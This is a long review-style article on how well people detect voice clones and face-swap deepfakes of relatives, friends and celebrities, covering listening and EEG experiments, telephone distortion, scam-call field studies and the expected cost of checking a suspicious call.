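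Familiarity may not be the only reason for the gap between 50% and 80%. The two public figures have very distinctive voices, which could be harder for the software to copy than those of the strangers, who were reading short phrases for a speech database. In one version of the survey, Wenger and colleagues told people that some clips would be fake. The warning made people more sceptical about almost all the strangers, but among the famous speakers it made a significant difference only for Trump.

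A later experiment with better clones found hardly any advantage from familiarity with the speaker. In *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025) played 80 clips of about ten seconds each to 28 native Spanish speakers, who classified each as natural or artificial. Half the clips were clones, each the best of at least three versions. The clips came from audiobooks and from interviews with Spanish and Japanese celebrities.

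For the Spanish interviews, the researchers also asked listeners whether they knew the celebrity's voice. Listeners were right 76.7% of the time for voices they knew and 73.9% for voices they didn't, which was not a significant difference. But the experiment was too small to rule out a useful advantage from knowing the voice. With 28 listeners and 20 Spanish clips, there were at most 560 judgments. Even if every judgment were independent and half the voices were familiar, the margin of error on the difference would be about seven percentage points, so the real effect could be anything from a small disadvantage to an advantage of about ten points.

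Speaking style mattered more than knowing the voice. Listeners detected 71% of the Spanish interview clones and wrongly called 23% of the real interviews artificial (d′ of about 1.3). For Spanish audiobooks, they detected 51% of the clones and wrongly called 37% of the real clips artificial (d′ of about 0.4). López-Jareño and colleagues had predicted this difference because spontaneous speech contains many hesitations, clicks and half-finished words that are hard for AI to reproduce. Language also mattered. Most of the listeners knew no Japanese, and their d′ for Japanese interviews was only about 0.4.

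The preliminary CREST results described earlier go further, since listeners did worse with fakes of Donald Trump than with fakes of the less famous Linus Sebastian. Hope McVean thinks a famous voice distracts listeners from the sound by bringing to mind everything they know and feel about the person. But with only two speakers, the difference could also come from the quality of each clone or from how easy each voice is to copy. The article also gives no false alarm rates, so listeners may have been equally good at telling real from fake in both cases but more inclined to call Sebastian's voice fake. McVean plans to test clones of friends and family next.

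### Voices learned in a laboratory

Roswandowitz, Kathiresan and colleagues (2024), in *Cortical-striatal brain network distinguishes deepfake from real speaker identity*, studied what a cloned voice preserves of the original. They taught 25 people to recognise four men by voice, face and name, until they could identify them about 97% of the time. In a brain scanner, the participants heard a real clip of one man and then 12 other clips, and said whether each was of the same man. The 12 clips were all real in some rounds and all clones in others.

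The participants were right 87% of the time with real voices and 69% with clones. With clones, being right meant accepting a clone of the man they had just heard and rejecting a clone of one of the other three. A high score with clones would therefore mean that they were convincing copies that kept much of what made each man recognisable. Participants failed to accept the correct man's clone 29% of the time and accepted another man's clone 30% of the time, which gives a d′ of about 1.1 for telling whose clone it was.

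The researchers also measured the clones' sound. Average pitch and pitch variation were close to the originals, but the spacing of the formants, the tiny irregularities in pitch from one vibration to the next, and the speed of speech all differed. In the kibbutz experiments described in the previous section, changing the formants harmed recognition the most, so the clones probably got wrong what people rely on to recognize a familiar voice.

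In the scans, the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, was less active when participants tried to identify clones than when they identified real voices. Its activity did not drop in the same way for clones when participants only had to compare the words, so Roswandowitz and colleagues suggest that it responds to sounds that are rewarding for the task at hand. Parts of the auditory cortex, which processes sound, responded more strongly to clones even when participants were only comparing the words, a task they did almost equally well with real voices (90%) and clones (89%). The brain can therefore register that a clone sounds different even when the listener isn't asked about it. The experiment did not test whether people could use that signal to decide that a voice was fake.

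The researchers cloned the voices with a method that was already old in 2024. Listeners learned the four voices from recordings, so they knew them much less well than they would know a friend's. No one had to judge whether a voice was real.

### A person's own voice

People have heard their own voice more than any other, but partly through the bones of the skull, so a recording sounds different from what they are used to. In *VoiceMorph*, Shimizu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested how people react to clones of their own voices. They recorded 21 people reading two sentences in a studio and cloned each voice from about ten seconds of speech. After watching a video to take their minds off the recording, participants listened to 131 clips and rated each from 1 to 7 for how much it sounded like their own voice.

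Participants gave the real recordings an average of 6.74 and the clone 4.36, only slightly above the midpoint of the scale. They partly recognised the clone, which was made from ten seconds of speech, but seldom mistook it for a recording. Rhythm may have helped them. The clone took about 8.4 seconds to read sentences that had taken participants 10.2, and participants said in interviews that they relied on the melody and timing of speech. They had also read the same sentences aloud shortly before, so their memory was fresher than it would normally be.

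Shimizu and colleagues also blended each clone with another person's voice in steps of 1%. On average, participants stopped recognising themselves when the other voice made up about 35% of the blend. The researchers defined this as a rating below 4. The unblended clone scored only 4.36, so the 35% figure depends heavily on how good the clone was. Older participants accepted more of the other voice, by about 0.6 percentage points for each year of age, but this result came from 17 people and only just reached statistical significance.

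Rosi and colleagues' experiment with friends also included clones of participants' own voices. Participants tended to prefer their friend's voice to their own, but for both voices they gave higher ratings to clones they thought sounded more like the original.

### Why the results disagree

The clones differed enormously in quality, and the studies asked different questions about them:

| Source | Recording used to make each clone | Speech that listeners heard | Question |
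|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues, 2021 survey | 30 seconds | Short clips in pairs | Same person? |
| Barnekow and colleagues, 2021 | About 3 hours | Single sentences with added distortion | Real or fake? |
| Understanding AI, 2023 | 30 minutes | Paragraphs of an article | Real or AI? |
| Roswandowitz and colleagues, 2024 | Two-word sentences | Two-word sentences | Same person? |
| Barrington and colleagues, 2025 | Two spoken answers | Read sentences and unscripted answers | Same person? Real or AI? |
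| López-Jareño and colleagues, 2025 | 1 to 2 minutes | Audiobooks and interviews | Natural or artificial? |
| Shimizu and colleagues, 2025 | About 10 seconds | Two read sentences | Is this your voice? |

Better cloning is probably the main reason. Wenger and colleagues and Barrington and colleagues both played strangers a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, and asked whether both were the same person. In 2021, 17% of the answers were "same". In 2025, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. Only the earlier survey offered "not sure" as an answer and warned some people about fakes, but those differences can hardly account for so large a change. The well-known 80% detection rate for familiar voices comes from the 2021 clones, so it is weak evidence of how well people would detect current ones.

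However, strangers can still hear a good deal of difference between some modern clones and the people they copy. In *VIPBench* (2026), 1,290 listeners compared pairs of clips. Pairs that matched a clone with its own speaker received an average score of 0.59 for sounding like one person, while pairs of real recordings from two different people received 0.26.

The studies' measures of familiarity also reveal little about how well listeners know a voice. *VIPBench* asked listeners to name the first speaker from four options, or to answer "I don't know", and counted the voice as familiar whenever the name was right. Someone who guessed every time would count as familiar with a quarter of the voices. López-Jareño and colleagues used a yes-or-no question, so a listener who had seen an actor in one film counted the same as a devoted fan. Grouping people who barely know a voice with people who know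 it well makes any advantage of familiarity look smaller than it is.

Being close to the speaker and knowing their everyday voice may matter more than how often someone has heard it. Lee's wife and siblings had heard him in conversation for years, while the clone had learned only from 30 minutes of reading aloud, so in principle they had far more to compare it with than a celebrity's audience has. The professor's colleagues are a counterexample, though it is unclear how often they had talked to him.

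Most of these experiments used calm speech, whereas a criminal posing as a relative in trouble needs a clone that sounds frightened. *A barrier or a booster?* (2026) tested whether Mandarin speakers could name the emotion in cloned voices, some familiar and some not. They recognised happiness better in familiar voices, but were no better at recognising any other emotion. They also took longer to respond to fearful speech when the voice was familiar. They did not judge whether the voices were real, so the delay could mean either that something sounded wrong to them or that fear in a voice they knew held their attention.

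## How a phone call changes what a listener notices

Timothy Lee's relatives had a warning and several minutes of clear speech to help them identify his clone. When a criminal calls, by contrast, the phone line removes part of the voice, the caller says little and may be crying, the screen may show a trusted name, the story leaves no time to think, and nobody has warned the relative that the voice could be a clone.

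### What the line removes

A landline carries only the part of a voice between roughly 340 and 3,700 Hz, according to *Telephone transmission and earwitnesses* by McDougall, Nolan and Hudson. Engineers call this narrowband speech. A man's pitch is often near 100 Hz and a woman's near 200 Hz, both below the band. Listeners still hear the pitch because the brain works it out from the spacing of the higher frequencies that get through. The fourth formant, one of the features that mattered most in the kibbutz experiments, lies near the top of the band in men and often above it in women.

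Mobile calls usually lose more of the voice. To save capacity, a mobile phone uses a program called a codec, which cuts speech into slices of about a fiftieth of a second and describes each slice in a few numbers. The phone sends those numbers instead of the sound, and the phone at the other end rebuilds a voice from them, so even a genuine caller's voice is partly a reconstruction. When the network is congested, some slices never arrive. Many newer calls carry a wider band of frequencies, but a call between two networks can drop back to the narrow band.

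McDougall and colleagues measured what a landline does to the memory of a new voice. They played one of five young men's voices to 100 people, who came back a week later and tried to pick him out of nine similar voices. Each combination of recordings had 25 listeners:

| First heard | Tested a week later | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Studio quality | Studio quality | 76% |
| Telephone | Telephone | 64% |
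| Studio quality | Telephone | 60% |
| Telephone | Studio quality | 32% |

The gap between 76% and 64% is only three listeners, which could easily be chance, and earlier studies of telephone voices disagree about whether the line hurts performance. The drop to 32% is too large to dismiss. Listeners' confidence did not follow the same pattern, so people who did worse because of the line seem not to have known it. Someone who has spoken to a sister for years both in person and by phone knows how she sounds each way, so the mismatch should affect them less.

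A phone line also makes different people sound more alike. In *Effects of the telephone on perceived voice similarity*, Nolan, McDougall and Hudson (2013) asked listeners to rate how similar pairs of voices sounded, and the same pairs seemed more similar over the telephone than in studio recordings. When one recording came from the telephone and the other from the studio, even two clips of the same man sounded less alike.

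Both effects should help an impostor. A clone's small errors are harder to hear if the line removes the frequencies where they occur, and a listener who hears something odd can blame the connection. How much these effects help is uncertain, because the experiments used real voices and listeners who did not know the speakers.

### Housemates on an answering machine

In *Telephone speaker recognition amongst members of a close social network*, Foulkes and Barron (2000) tested a group of male university friends who had lived together for two years. Ten of the friends and two men from outside the group each called an answering machine from a mobile phone and read a scripted message. The friends then listened to eight- to ten-second samples and tried to name each speaker, knowing that a voice might not belong to any of them.

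Some listeners did much better than others, and one did not recognise his own voice. The group found several speakers easy to identify but consistently got others wrong. The friends identified most reliably had strong regional accents, unusually high or low voices, or pitch that varied a great deal or hardly at all. Those with average pitch were the hardest to identify. If the same holds for clones, a person with an ordinary voice would be easier to impersonate than one with a striking voice.

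The housemates also sometimes mistook the two outsiders for friends, though neither outsider was trying to sound like one. The couples in the second section almost never mistook a stranger for their partner, and the kibbutz members usually named nobody when they were unsure. Both groups heard better recordings, and the couples had to recognise only one familiar person. The housemates heard a poor line and knew the voice could be any of ten friends, which is closer to the position of a grandmother with nine grandchildren who hears a young man say "it's me".

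The study tested one group of young men, and mobile phones sounded worse in 2000 than they do now. Still, it shows that two years of living together do not guarantee recognition over the phone, which is a useful corrective to the couples' 99%.

### A few seconds of a frightened voice

A call can also be too short for a listener to be sure who is speaking. *A method for calculating the strength of evidence* (Rosas, Sommerhoff and Morrison, 2019) describes a criminal case in which a woman rang the emergency services from the boot of a parked car while two men talked in the background, mostly unintelligibly. The suspect's relatives and friends listened to the recording, and some recognised his voice in a stretch of about three seconds.

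Rosas and colleagues think the procedure probably biased the listeners, who could guess whom the police had in mind. They recommend mixing the recording with others from familiar and unfamiliar speakers, and then asking how much a claim of recognition is worth. Their measure is a ratio, called a Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = P(listener claims to recognise her | it is her) ÷ P(listener claims to recognise her | it is somebody else)

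The value of "it sounds just like her" as evidence depends on how often a listener would say it when the speaker is her, divided by how often they would say it when the speaker is somebody else. If that ratio is 1, the claim is worthless as evidence. The answers of the strangers tested by Barrington and colleagues give a rough idea of how cloning changes the ratio. It is about 9 (100% ÷ 11%) when the alternative is a real person with a similar voice, but only 1.2 (100% ÷ 83%) when the alternative is a clone. A mother would do better than those strangers, but her ratio also falls when the alternative is a good clone, so "it sounds just like her" becomes a poor reason to believe the caller.

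Distress makes it even harder to recognise a voice. Sobbing changes a speaker's pitch and breaks up the words, and whispering removes pitch. Workmates can often still name a whispering colleague, but they also mistake whispering strangers for people they know. Most parents have seldom heard an adult child cry in terror, so they are in the same position as the students who knew only their lecturers' teaching voices. Listeners can also attribute anything that sounds wrong to fear, as they seem to have done with the interviewer's supposed illness in the Zoom experiment by Wenger and colleagues, and fear is a more convincing explanation than a cold.

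The listener's state matters too. McDougall and colleagues list emotion and stress among the factors that affect how well a crime witness remembers a voice, though those witnesses must later identify a stranger.

### The name on the screen

Before the caller speaks, the phone has usually displayed a name by matching the incoming number to the owner's contacts. If a criminal fakes a contact's number, which is known as spoofing, the phone displays that contact's name. The listener then hears the voice with a name already in mind, much like the relatives in the criminal case.

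*Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the few large tests on people who did not know they were in a study. Over one working week, Tu and colleagues placed automated scam calls to 3,000 staff at Arizona State University, in ten groups of 300. A recorded message asked people to enter the last four digits of their Social Security number. The system recorded only that someone had pressed a digit. Tu and colleagues counted people who entered digits as possibly tricked, unless they later said the call had not convinced them.

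Two groups got a call from an invented university payroll office warning that their pay would be withheld. The call tricked 21 of 300 people when the screen showed only a number, and 31 of 300 when it also showed the office's name. Tu and colleagues' summary presents spoofed caller ID as a key factor, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.147). With groups of this size, the true effect of showing the name could be anything from tricking slightly fewer people to tricking eight more in every hundred.

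Whether a human or a computer had recorded the message made no significant difference (six of 300 people tricked against two of 300). Who the caller claimed to be made a much clearer difference. The two comparable messages from the invented university office tricked 39 of 600 people, while two from the tax authority tricked three of 600. The university calls also showed a local area code, which may have contributed. Most calls went to voicemail, so these figures understate how often the scam worked on people who listened.

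If a plausible office that nobody had heard of can raise the success rate this much, a close relative's name and photograph could raise it further. Tu and colleagues did not test personal contacts, however.

### Staged scams with a friend's voice

*You Creep! It Really Worked!* did test them, on a far smaller scale, in staged calls within seven pairs of relatives or friends. The cloned voice made the kind of request scammers make. The researchers then asked the receivers and the people whose voices they had cloned about the experience, and sorted their answers into recurring themes (thematic analysis).

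They concluded that the calls were highly effective at persuading receivers to comply. Both groups thought the scam would work best as a family emergency, such as a child held for ransom, a grandchild under arrest or a relative in a car accident. The only immediate defence they could see was a code word that the family had agreed in advance.

Seven receivers are enough to show that the method can work outside a laboratory listening test on people who know the speaker, and to learn how the call feels to them. They are too few to tell us much about how often it works. Even if all seven had done what the caller asked, the true rate among similar people could be as low as 59%. The receivers also got the voice and the caller ID together, so it isn't clear which persuaded them. A receiver who trusted the name on the screen may have paid little attention to the voice. Separating the two effects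 would take many more than seven pairs, split into at least four groups so that the real and cloned voices each call from both known and unknown numbers.

The participants' faith in the emergency story is an opinion about other people's behaviour, but larger studies give it some support.

### The story and the rush

In *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026) gave 4,100 American adults one scam each, as a recording or a transcript, and asked whether they would comply. The callers were AI voices or humans. Some claimed to be from a credit card company or an email provider, and others asked for a donation. One scam involved a grandmother and the police, and another used the cloned voice of a sister in distress.

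Overall, 16.5% of people said they would or might comply. For the story about a sister in distress, 36% did, and the odds of compliance were about five times those for the credit card scam. With about 110 people for each version, the 36% has a margin of error of around nine points. The sister in the story was not any participant's own sister, and participants knew they were answering a survey. They were therefore rating how well the story would work on them, without the recognition or panic that a real call would bring.

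The strongest predictor of compliance was how persuasive people found the caller, whether they thought the caller was human or AI. So noticing that a voice is synthetic may not be enough to protect someone. This is plausible for a call from a bank, since banks use automated voices, but less plausible for a call from a sister. The finding is also a correlation between two answers each person gave about the same recording, and someone already inclined to comply would probably call the caller persuasive for that reason.

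These listeners also tended to suspect that any caller was AI. They labelled about 70% of the AI voices as AI, but recognised human callers as human only 24% to 46% of the time. That gives a d′ of roughly −0.2 to 0.4, which means they had little or no ability to tell AI voices from human ones. In the experiments by Lavan and colleagues, where the sentences were harmless, listeners tended to answer "human" instead. A scam script seems to make people doubt the voice whether or not it is real.

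The smaller study *Can You Tell It's AI?* suggests why their doubts were so inaccurate. Its 22 listeners relied on pauses, filler words and emotion as signs of a human speaker. But the scripts for the AI and human voices contained the same "uhs" and "ums", so filler words couldn't help listeners tell them apart. Listeners were often fairly confident when they were wrong.

General suspicion stops many scam calls. In *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026), phone scams succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 48.3% for phishing emails, and people most often refused calls out of distrust. But people direct that distrust at callers they don't know. Victims interviewed for *Experiencing Deceptive AI* relied on familiar voices and social context instead of checking, and they checked least when the person imitated was someone they knew only moderately well.

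Impersonators rush listeners to leave them no time to check any remaining doubts. A father who would call his son's flatmate if he had an hour has to judge by the voice alone if he has three minutes. Few experiments have measured the effect of this time pressure separately from the rest of the caller's story.

### What a doubt is worth

Most listeners who notice something odd carry on with the call, as the students did in the Zoom experiment, and there is a good statistical reason for it.

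Imagine that one call in 1,000 from a relative is fake, and that a listener has doubts about 90% of the fakes and 5% of the genuine calls. Out of 100,000 calls, 100 are fake and 99,900 are real. The listener doubts 90 of the fakes and 4,995 of the real calls, so the share of doubtful calls that are fake is:

90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) ≈ 1.8%

Fewer than two doubts in 100 are justified. Someone who receives 1,000 calls a year from relatives would have a mistaken doubt about once a week, and would soon learn to ignore these doubts. This hypothetical listener is exceptionally good, with a d′ of about 2.9. The strangers Barrington and colleagues tested caught 61% of clones and doubted 33% of real voices. At those rates, fewer than two doubts in 1,000 would be justified.

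A doubt is still worth checking even though it is usually wrong, because falling for a scam does far more harm than ringing back a real relative. Suppose the scam would take $10,000 and ringing back costs $5 in time and awkwardness. After a doubt, the chance of a fake is 1.8%, so the expected loss from carrying on is about $177 for someone who would otherwise pay. If only one listener in three would pay, the expected loss is about $59, still well above $5.

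The conclusion depends on how common fakes are. If one call in 100,000 is fake, which may be closer to the real rate for most families, the chance that a call is fake when the listener doubts the voice falls to about 0.02%, and the expected loss falls to $1.80. At that rate, a person who ignores an odd-sounding voice is behaving sensibly.

What the caller wants is a better guide than how the caller sounds. Suppose that every fake call includes an urgent request for money and that one genuine call in 200 does. With one fake in 1,000 calls, the three possible reasons to check compare as follows:

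| Reason to check | Fake calls checked (of 100) | Real calls checked (of 99,900) | Share of checked calls that are fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt, exceptional listener | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| Doubt, listener as good as the strangers | 61 | 32,967 | 0.2% |
| Urgent request for money | 100 | About 500 | 17% |

Checking every urgent request catches more fakes with a tenth of the effort, and it requires no skill at recognizing fake voices. It is still worthwhile when only one call in 100,000 is fake, because the expected loss is then about $20 per request. The one-in-200 figure is invented, and a family with a student son who is always short of money would have many more genuine requests to check. Considering doubts about the voice as well as the request would help less than it might seem, because a real relative in trouble also sounds strange.

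Fakes may also become more common. Heiding and colleagues estimate that scam calls made by people on American wages lose about $27 an hour, while several AI voice systems could already make $1 to $3 an hour before development costs. The estimate covers scams in general, and cloning a particular relative's voice takes more preparation, but cheaper calls should still raise the share of calls that are fake, making a listener's doubts more likely to be right.

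The $5 is the weak point in the argument. Questioning a voice can feel like an insult even in a research interview, and asking a sobbing daughter to prove who she is would feel much worse. Checking still usually does little harm, because a daughter who truly needs bail money loses only ten minutes. But the scammer can make checking seem riskier than it is. A caller who claims to be holding her for ransom can forbid her parents to hang up, which makes calling her own number look like the most dangerous thing they could do.

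## Faces and video of people the viewer knows

A parent who doubts a voice on the phone can ask the caller to switch to video, but this may not expose an impersonation because face swaps now run in real time during video calls. Most people can recognise a relative in a blurred photograph or across a station platform, but experiments with celebrities suggest that knowing a face makes people more likely to accept pictures of it as genuine, whether they are real or fake.

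### Why a bad picture is enough

People recognise familiar faces in conditions where they struggle to recognise unfamiliar ones. *More than a sum of parts* describes an experiment in which people studied photographs of faces and later tried to recognise them. Changing the angle and expression between the two stages made no difference for familiar faces, but caused a large drop in accuracy for unfamiliar ones. In another experiment, people matched photographs to poor-quality images from security cameras. Participants who personally knew the people pictured were right about 90% of the time, and strangers did significantly worse with the same images.

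Sorting tasks give the same result for faces as they did for the lecturers' voices. *Within-person face recognition strongly correlates with objective face processing assessments* summarises a 2011 study in which Jenkins and colleagues asked people to sort photographs of two Dutch celebrities by person. British participants, who had never seen the celebrities, mistook photographs of one person for several people, while Dutch participants correctly sorted the photographs into two piles. In *The Role of Within-Person Variability in Forming Stable Face Representations* (Andrews and Burton, 2013), participants who sorted photographs of two strangers without knowing how many people there were made 7.5 piles on average.

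The usual explanation, as with voices, is that people know from experience how a familiar person varies. They have seen a friend's face in many situations, but they often see a stranger's face in a single image, as *Face search in CCTV surveillance* points out.

This skill may not help against fakes. A woman who can identify her brother from a few blurred pixels will find more than enough detail in a face swap to recognize him. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, ask whether familiarity makes people stricter or more forgiving when they judge faces, as the study of couples did for voices. Earlier research supports both answers. Viewers notice even small alterations to photographs of familiar faces, but the better they know someone, the more they tend to think any picture of that person is a good likeness.

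### One person's face on another person's body

A face swap combines one person's face with another person's gestures. When a criminal uses a son's face on a video call, the eyes and mouth look like the son's, but the shrugs, hand movements and head tilts are the criminal's. The son's parents know both his face and his gestures.

Lip-syncing instead starts from real footage of the target and alters the mouth to match new words. A wife watching a lip-synced video of her husband sees his own gestures, but he made them while saying something else.

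Tauscher, Castillo and colleagues (2021), in *EEG-based Analysis of the Impact of Familiarity*, studied face swaps of people whom the viewers knew personally. They recorded the viewers' brain activity with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical signals through electrodes on the scalp. The five viewers had worked with some of the actors in a face-swap dataset for more than two years. The researchers chose ten genuine clips and ten swaps, partly based on how realistic earlier viewers had found the swaps. The viewers knew both people in four of the swaps, one person in two, and neither in four. Each viewer watched 120 five-second clips, including repeats.

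Brain responses to the swaps that mixed a known person with a stranger differed from responses to the other clips within 200 milliseconds. About 100 milliseconds after the mixed clips began, the recordings showed a response that usually follows something unpredictable. A response linked to seeing faces came between 130 and 200 milliseconds after every kind of clip began, but it was strongest for the mixed swaps.

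Tauscher and colleagues then trained a statistical model to tell from the recordings whether a viewer was watching a genuine clip or a swap. It succeeded when the viewer knew at least one of the two people. Its accuracy was related to how much personal contact the viewer had with the actor, which is encouraging for close friends and relatives. But it was also related to how well the viewer knew the dataset, so some viewers may have been responding to clips they had seen before.

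The viewers only had to watch, so the experiment cannot show whether they would have called any clip fake. Brain responses can differ without the person noticing anything wrong, as scans of people listening to cloned voices showed. The study also had only five viewers and two mixed swaps. Each clip appeared many times, so the model may have learned to recognise particular clips, although it could have done the same with clips of strangers. The study is early evidence, from face swaps that are now old, that the brain of someone close to the person shown may register a mismatch between face and body.

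A larger experiment with celebrities found no such signal. Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake*, showed 24 students 104 silent clips of about 13 seconds each, and recorded their eye movements and, for 20 of them, usable EEG data. Neither measure differed significantly between genuine clips and deepfakes. However, the researchers measured brain activity in one-second steps, too coarse to catch a response lasting a tenth of a second, and none of the students knew the people on screen personally. The results are therefore compatible with those of the experiment with colleagues, which nobody appears to have repeated.

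### Recognising celebrities in deepfakes

Researchers have more evidence about viewers' stated judgments, though mostly of celebrity videos. Nas and de Kleijn (2024), in *Conspiracy thinking and social media use*, recruited 130 people with an average age of 20, mainly through Leiden University. Each judged 174 silent clips of 59 celebrities (59 genuine clips and 115 face swaps). After each clip, they said whether it was authentic or a deepfake and whether they were familiar with the celebrity.

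On average, participants correctly identified 79% of the fakes and 82% of the genuine clips, a d′ of about 1.7. Their odds of answering correctly were 124% higher when they knew the celebrity. For example, someone who was right about 75% of clips of unfamiliar people would be right about 87% of clips of familiar ones.

That is a large benefit, but its source is unclear. Nas and de Kleijn analysed genuine and fake clips together, so part of the improvement could come from viewers recognising genuine clips of people they knew. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because two-thirds of the clips were fake. The dataset also swapped the celebrities' faces with one another, so a viewer might have known both the face and the body, whereas a scammer's victim would know only the face.

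Arisoy and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, using clips from the same dataset and others of heavily filmed people such as Barack Obama. Without telling viewers that the study was about deepfakes, they introduced each person in a short video, then showed a series of clips and asked after each whether the speaker was that person. Viewers accepted 32% of the fakes of well-known celebrities, but only 20% of the fakes of three people they had just been introduced to as "Person 1", "Person 2" and "Person 3". Arisoy and colleagues conclude that familiarity offered no protection.

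But viewers also rejected far more genuine clips of the three unfamiliar people, as Arisoy and colleagues acknowledge. The signal detection formulas can separate this caution from skill, with a rejected fake counting as a hit and a rejected genuine clip as a false alarm. The table gives the results, along with those of an experiment on still images by Kramer and colleagues:

| Images | Familiarity | Fakes rejected | Genuine items rejected | d′ | c |
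|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent video (Arisoy and colleagues) | Well-known celebrities | 68% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Silent video (Arisoy and colleagues) | People just introduced | 80% | 28% | 1.4 | −0.1 |
| Still images (Kramer and colleagues) | Highest rating | 29% | 21% | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Still images (Kramer and colleagues) | Lowest rating | 34% | 41% | −0.2 | 0.3 |

In both experiments, people were slightly better at telling fakes from genuine items when they knew the person, but they were also more inclined to judge any item genuine. The second effect outweighed the first, so they mistook more fakes for genuine items when they knew the person than when they didn't.

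Arisoy and colleagues asked viewers to judge identity, so a viewer who thought "that's Obama, but the video looks odd" would probably have answered yes and been counted as deceived. When asked the same question about real people who closely resembled Obama, Donald Trump or Tom Cruise, viewers accepted only 8% of the clips. Evidently, people who can easily reject a lookalike can still accept a video of a stranger who has been given the familiar person's face.

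### AI-generated photographs

Kramer and colleagues gave ChatGPT a photograph of each of 100 celebrities and asked for a new still image of the same person in a different pose. They adjusted the brightness, colour and sharpness of the generated images to match the originals. Then 115 people judged whether each picture was real or generated, with the celebrity's name above it, and rated how well they had known the face beforehand on a seven-point scale. Overall, participants did no better than chance, with a d′ of 0.10.

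Between the lowest and highest familiarity ratings, the estimated share of real photographs that people accepted as real rose from 59% to 79%. The share of generated images that they recognized as generated did not rise and probably fell slightly, from 34% to 29%.

Having real photographs to compare did help. In the next experiment, 127 people saw each picture between two others of the same celebrity that were labelled as real. They caught 56% of the generated images, compared with 32% without the extra photographs, and d′ rose to 0.46. When another 120 people saw three unlabelled pictures and had to find the fake, if there was one, they found it 33% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A relative usually has hundreds of photographs that are certainly real, so it is worth comparing a suspicious picture with them, though even with labelled photographs people missed nearly half the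 fakes.

These celebrity images are an imperfect guide to what would happen within a family. Kramer and colleagues think ChatGPT probably copied the most famous faces best because they appeared most often in its training data. A model that wasn't trained on pictures of a private person might produce less convincing images of them, and their spouse knows their face far better than a fan knows an actor's. In *The neural dynamics of familiar face recognition*, Wiese, Schweinberger and Kovács stress that familiar faces differ greatly in how long and how intensely people have been exposed to them. However, image generators have improved since these pictures were made.

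### Home video

Much of the footage in deepfake research shows a well-lit person facing the camera, whereas the videos relatives send each other are often shaky and dim. Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian (2026), in *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos*, compared how well people detect deepfakes in these two kinds of footage. They had volunteers film themselves at home doing everyday things such as drinking coffee or opening a closet, then made face swaps of the recordings with five publicly available tools. The resulting collection, CharadesDF, contains 1,000 clips. One hundred people each judged 60 of these clips, and another hundred each judged 60 clips from a standard collection of YouTube footage.

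People correctly judged 78.4% of the home videos and 74.3% of the YouTube clips. The two collections used different face-swapping methods, so the difference does not show that home video makes fakes easier to spot, but people evidently coped with the format. In contrast, the average accuracy of 95 automated detectors fell from 61.0% on the YouTube clips to 53.7% on the home videos, barely better than chance.

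People's accuracy on the YouTube clips rose from about 67% when the face took up little of the frame to about 87% when it was large. Exaggerated facial expressions made people somewhat less accurate on the home videos, so they may also be worse at spotting a fake call from a relative who seems to be in tears.

When Postiglione and colleagues combined the ratings for each clip, usually from about six people, and gave more weight to the better judges, accuracy on the home videos rose to 92.8%. Individuals were confidently wrong 17% of the time, but the combined judgment was confidently wrong only 1% of the time, always by mistaking a fake for a real video. A scammer who tells a mother not to involve anyone else therefore deprives her of a second opinion on the video.

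Participants could not have known the people they were watching. The researchers excluded everyone who had appeared in the home videos from judging them, to stop familiarity from affecting the results. Giving the same test to the volunteers' families would directly measure what familiarity adds.

People also can't rely on feeling unsure when they see a fake. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), 195 participants correctly identified 79% of real videos and 72% of deepfakes, but were equally confident about both.

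### What sound adds to the picture

Almost all of the video experiments above with familiar people used silent clips. *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video* (Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) compared sound and picture using speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Half of the speeches were real, and half were fabricated, with altered video and new audio. Each participant saw or heard each speech in one randomly chosen form and said whether it was fabricated.

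The original fakes used voice actors imitating the presidents. In a later experiment, Groh and colleagues improved the video and replaced the actors with text-to-speech software trained on the presidents' voices:

| Form of the speech | Correct, voice actors | Correct, text-to-speech |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Audio alone | 81% | 65% |
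| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

With voice actors, seeing the speaker as well as hearing the speech added little to accuracy. With cloned voices, the audio was much less revealing, and seeing the speaker as well raised accuracy by nine percentage points. The experiments differed in other ways too, as participants in the earlier one knew that half the speeches were fake and learned after each answer whether they had been right. But the results suggest that the picture helps more as voice clones improve. A fake video has to get the face and the voice right and also match them to each other, which gives a viewer more chances to notice a mistake.

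The advantage of video was even clearer when people weren't asked directly about authenticity. Groh and colleagues asked 200 people only what came to mind after each item. Their comments expressed suspicion about 32% of the fake videos with sound and 6% of the real ones. With audio alone, the figures were 13% and 9%, so people rarely noticed a cloned voice unless they could also see the speaker. Some participants had seen an obvious deepfake at the start, which made them more suspicious of both fake and real speeches. Even so, participants expressed no suspicion about roughly two-thirds of the fake videos.

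Convincing video can also make a false voice more believable. In another experiment, Groh and colleagues played real speeches by the two presidents, replacing the voice with an actor's in half of them. Participants thought they were hearing an actor 55% of the time with only the audio, but 45% of the time when they also saw the real footage. Switching a suspicious call to video may therefore help a parent spot a bad fake, but a convincing one could make them trust the voice more.

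### Live video calls

In a live call, unlike a recorded clip, the viewer can control what happens next. A mother can interrupt, tell a joke, or ask her son to stand up and show her the room. Groh and colleagues note that the software they used works best on someone who is facing forward and already speaking, and that convincing fakes are harder to make when a person moves, turns their head or interacts with others. Real-time software also has to produce each frame immediately, with no chance to redo a bad one.

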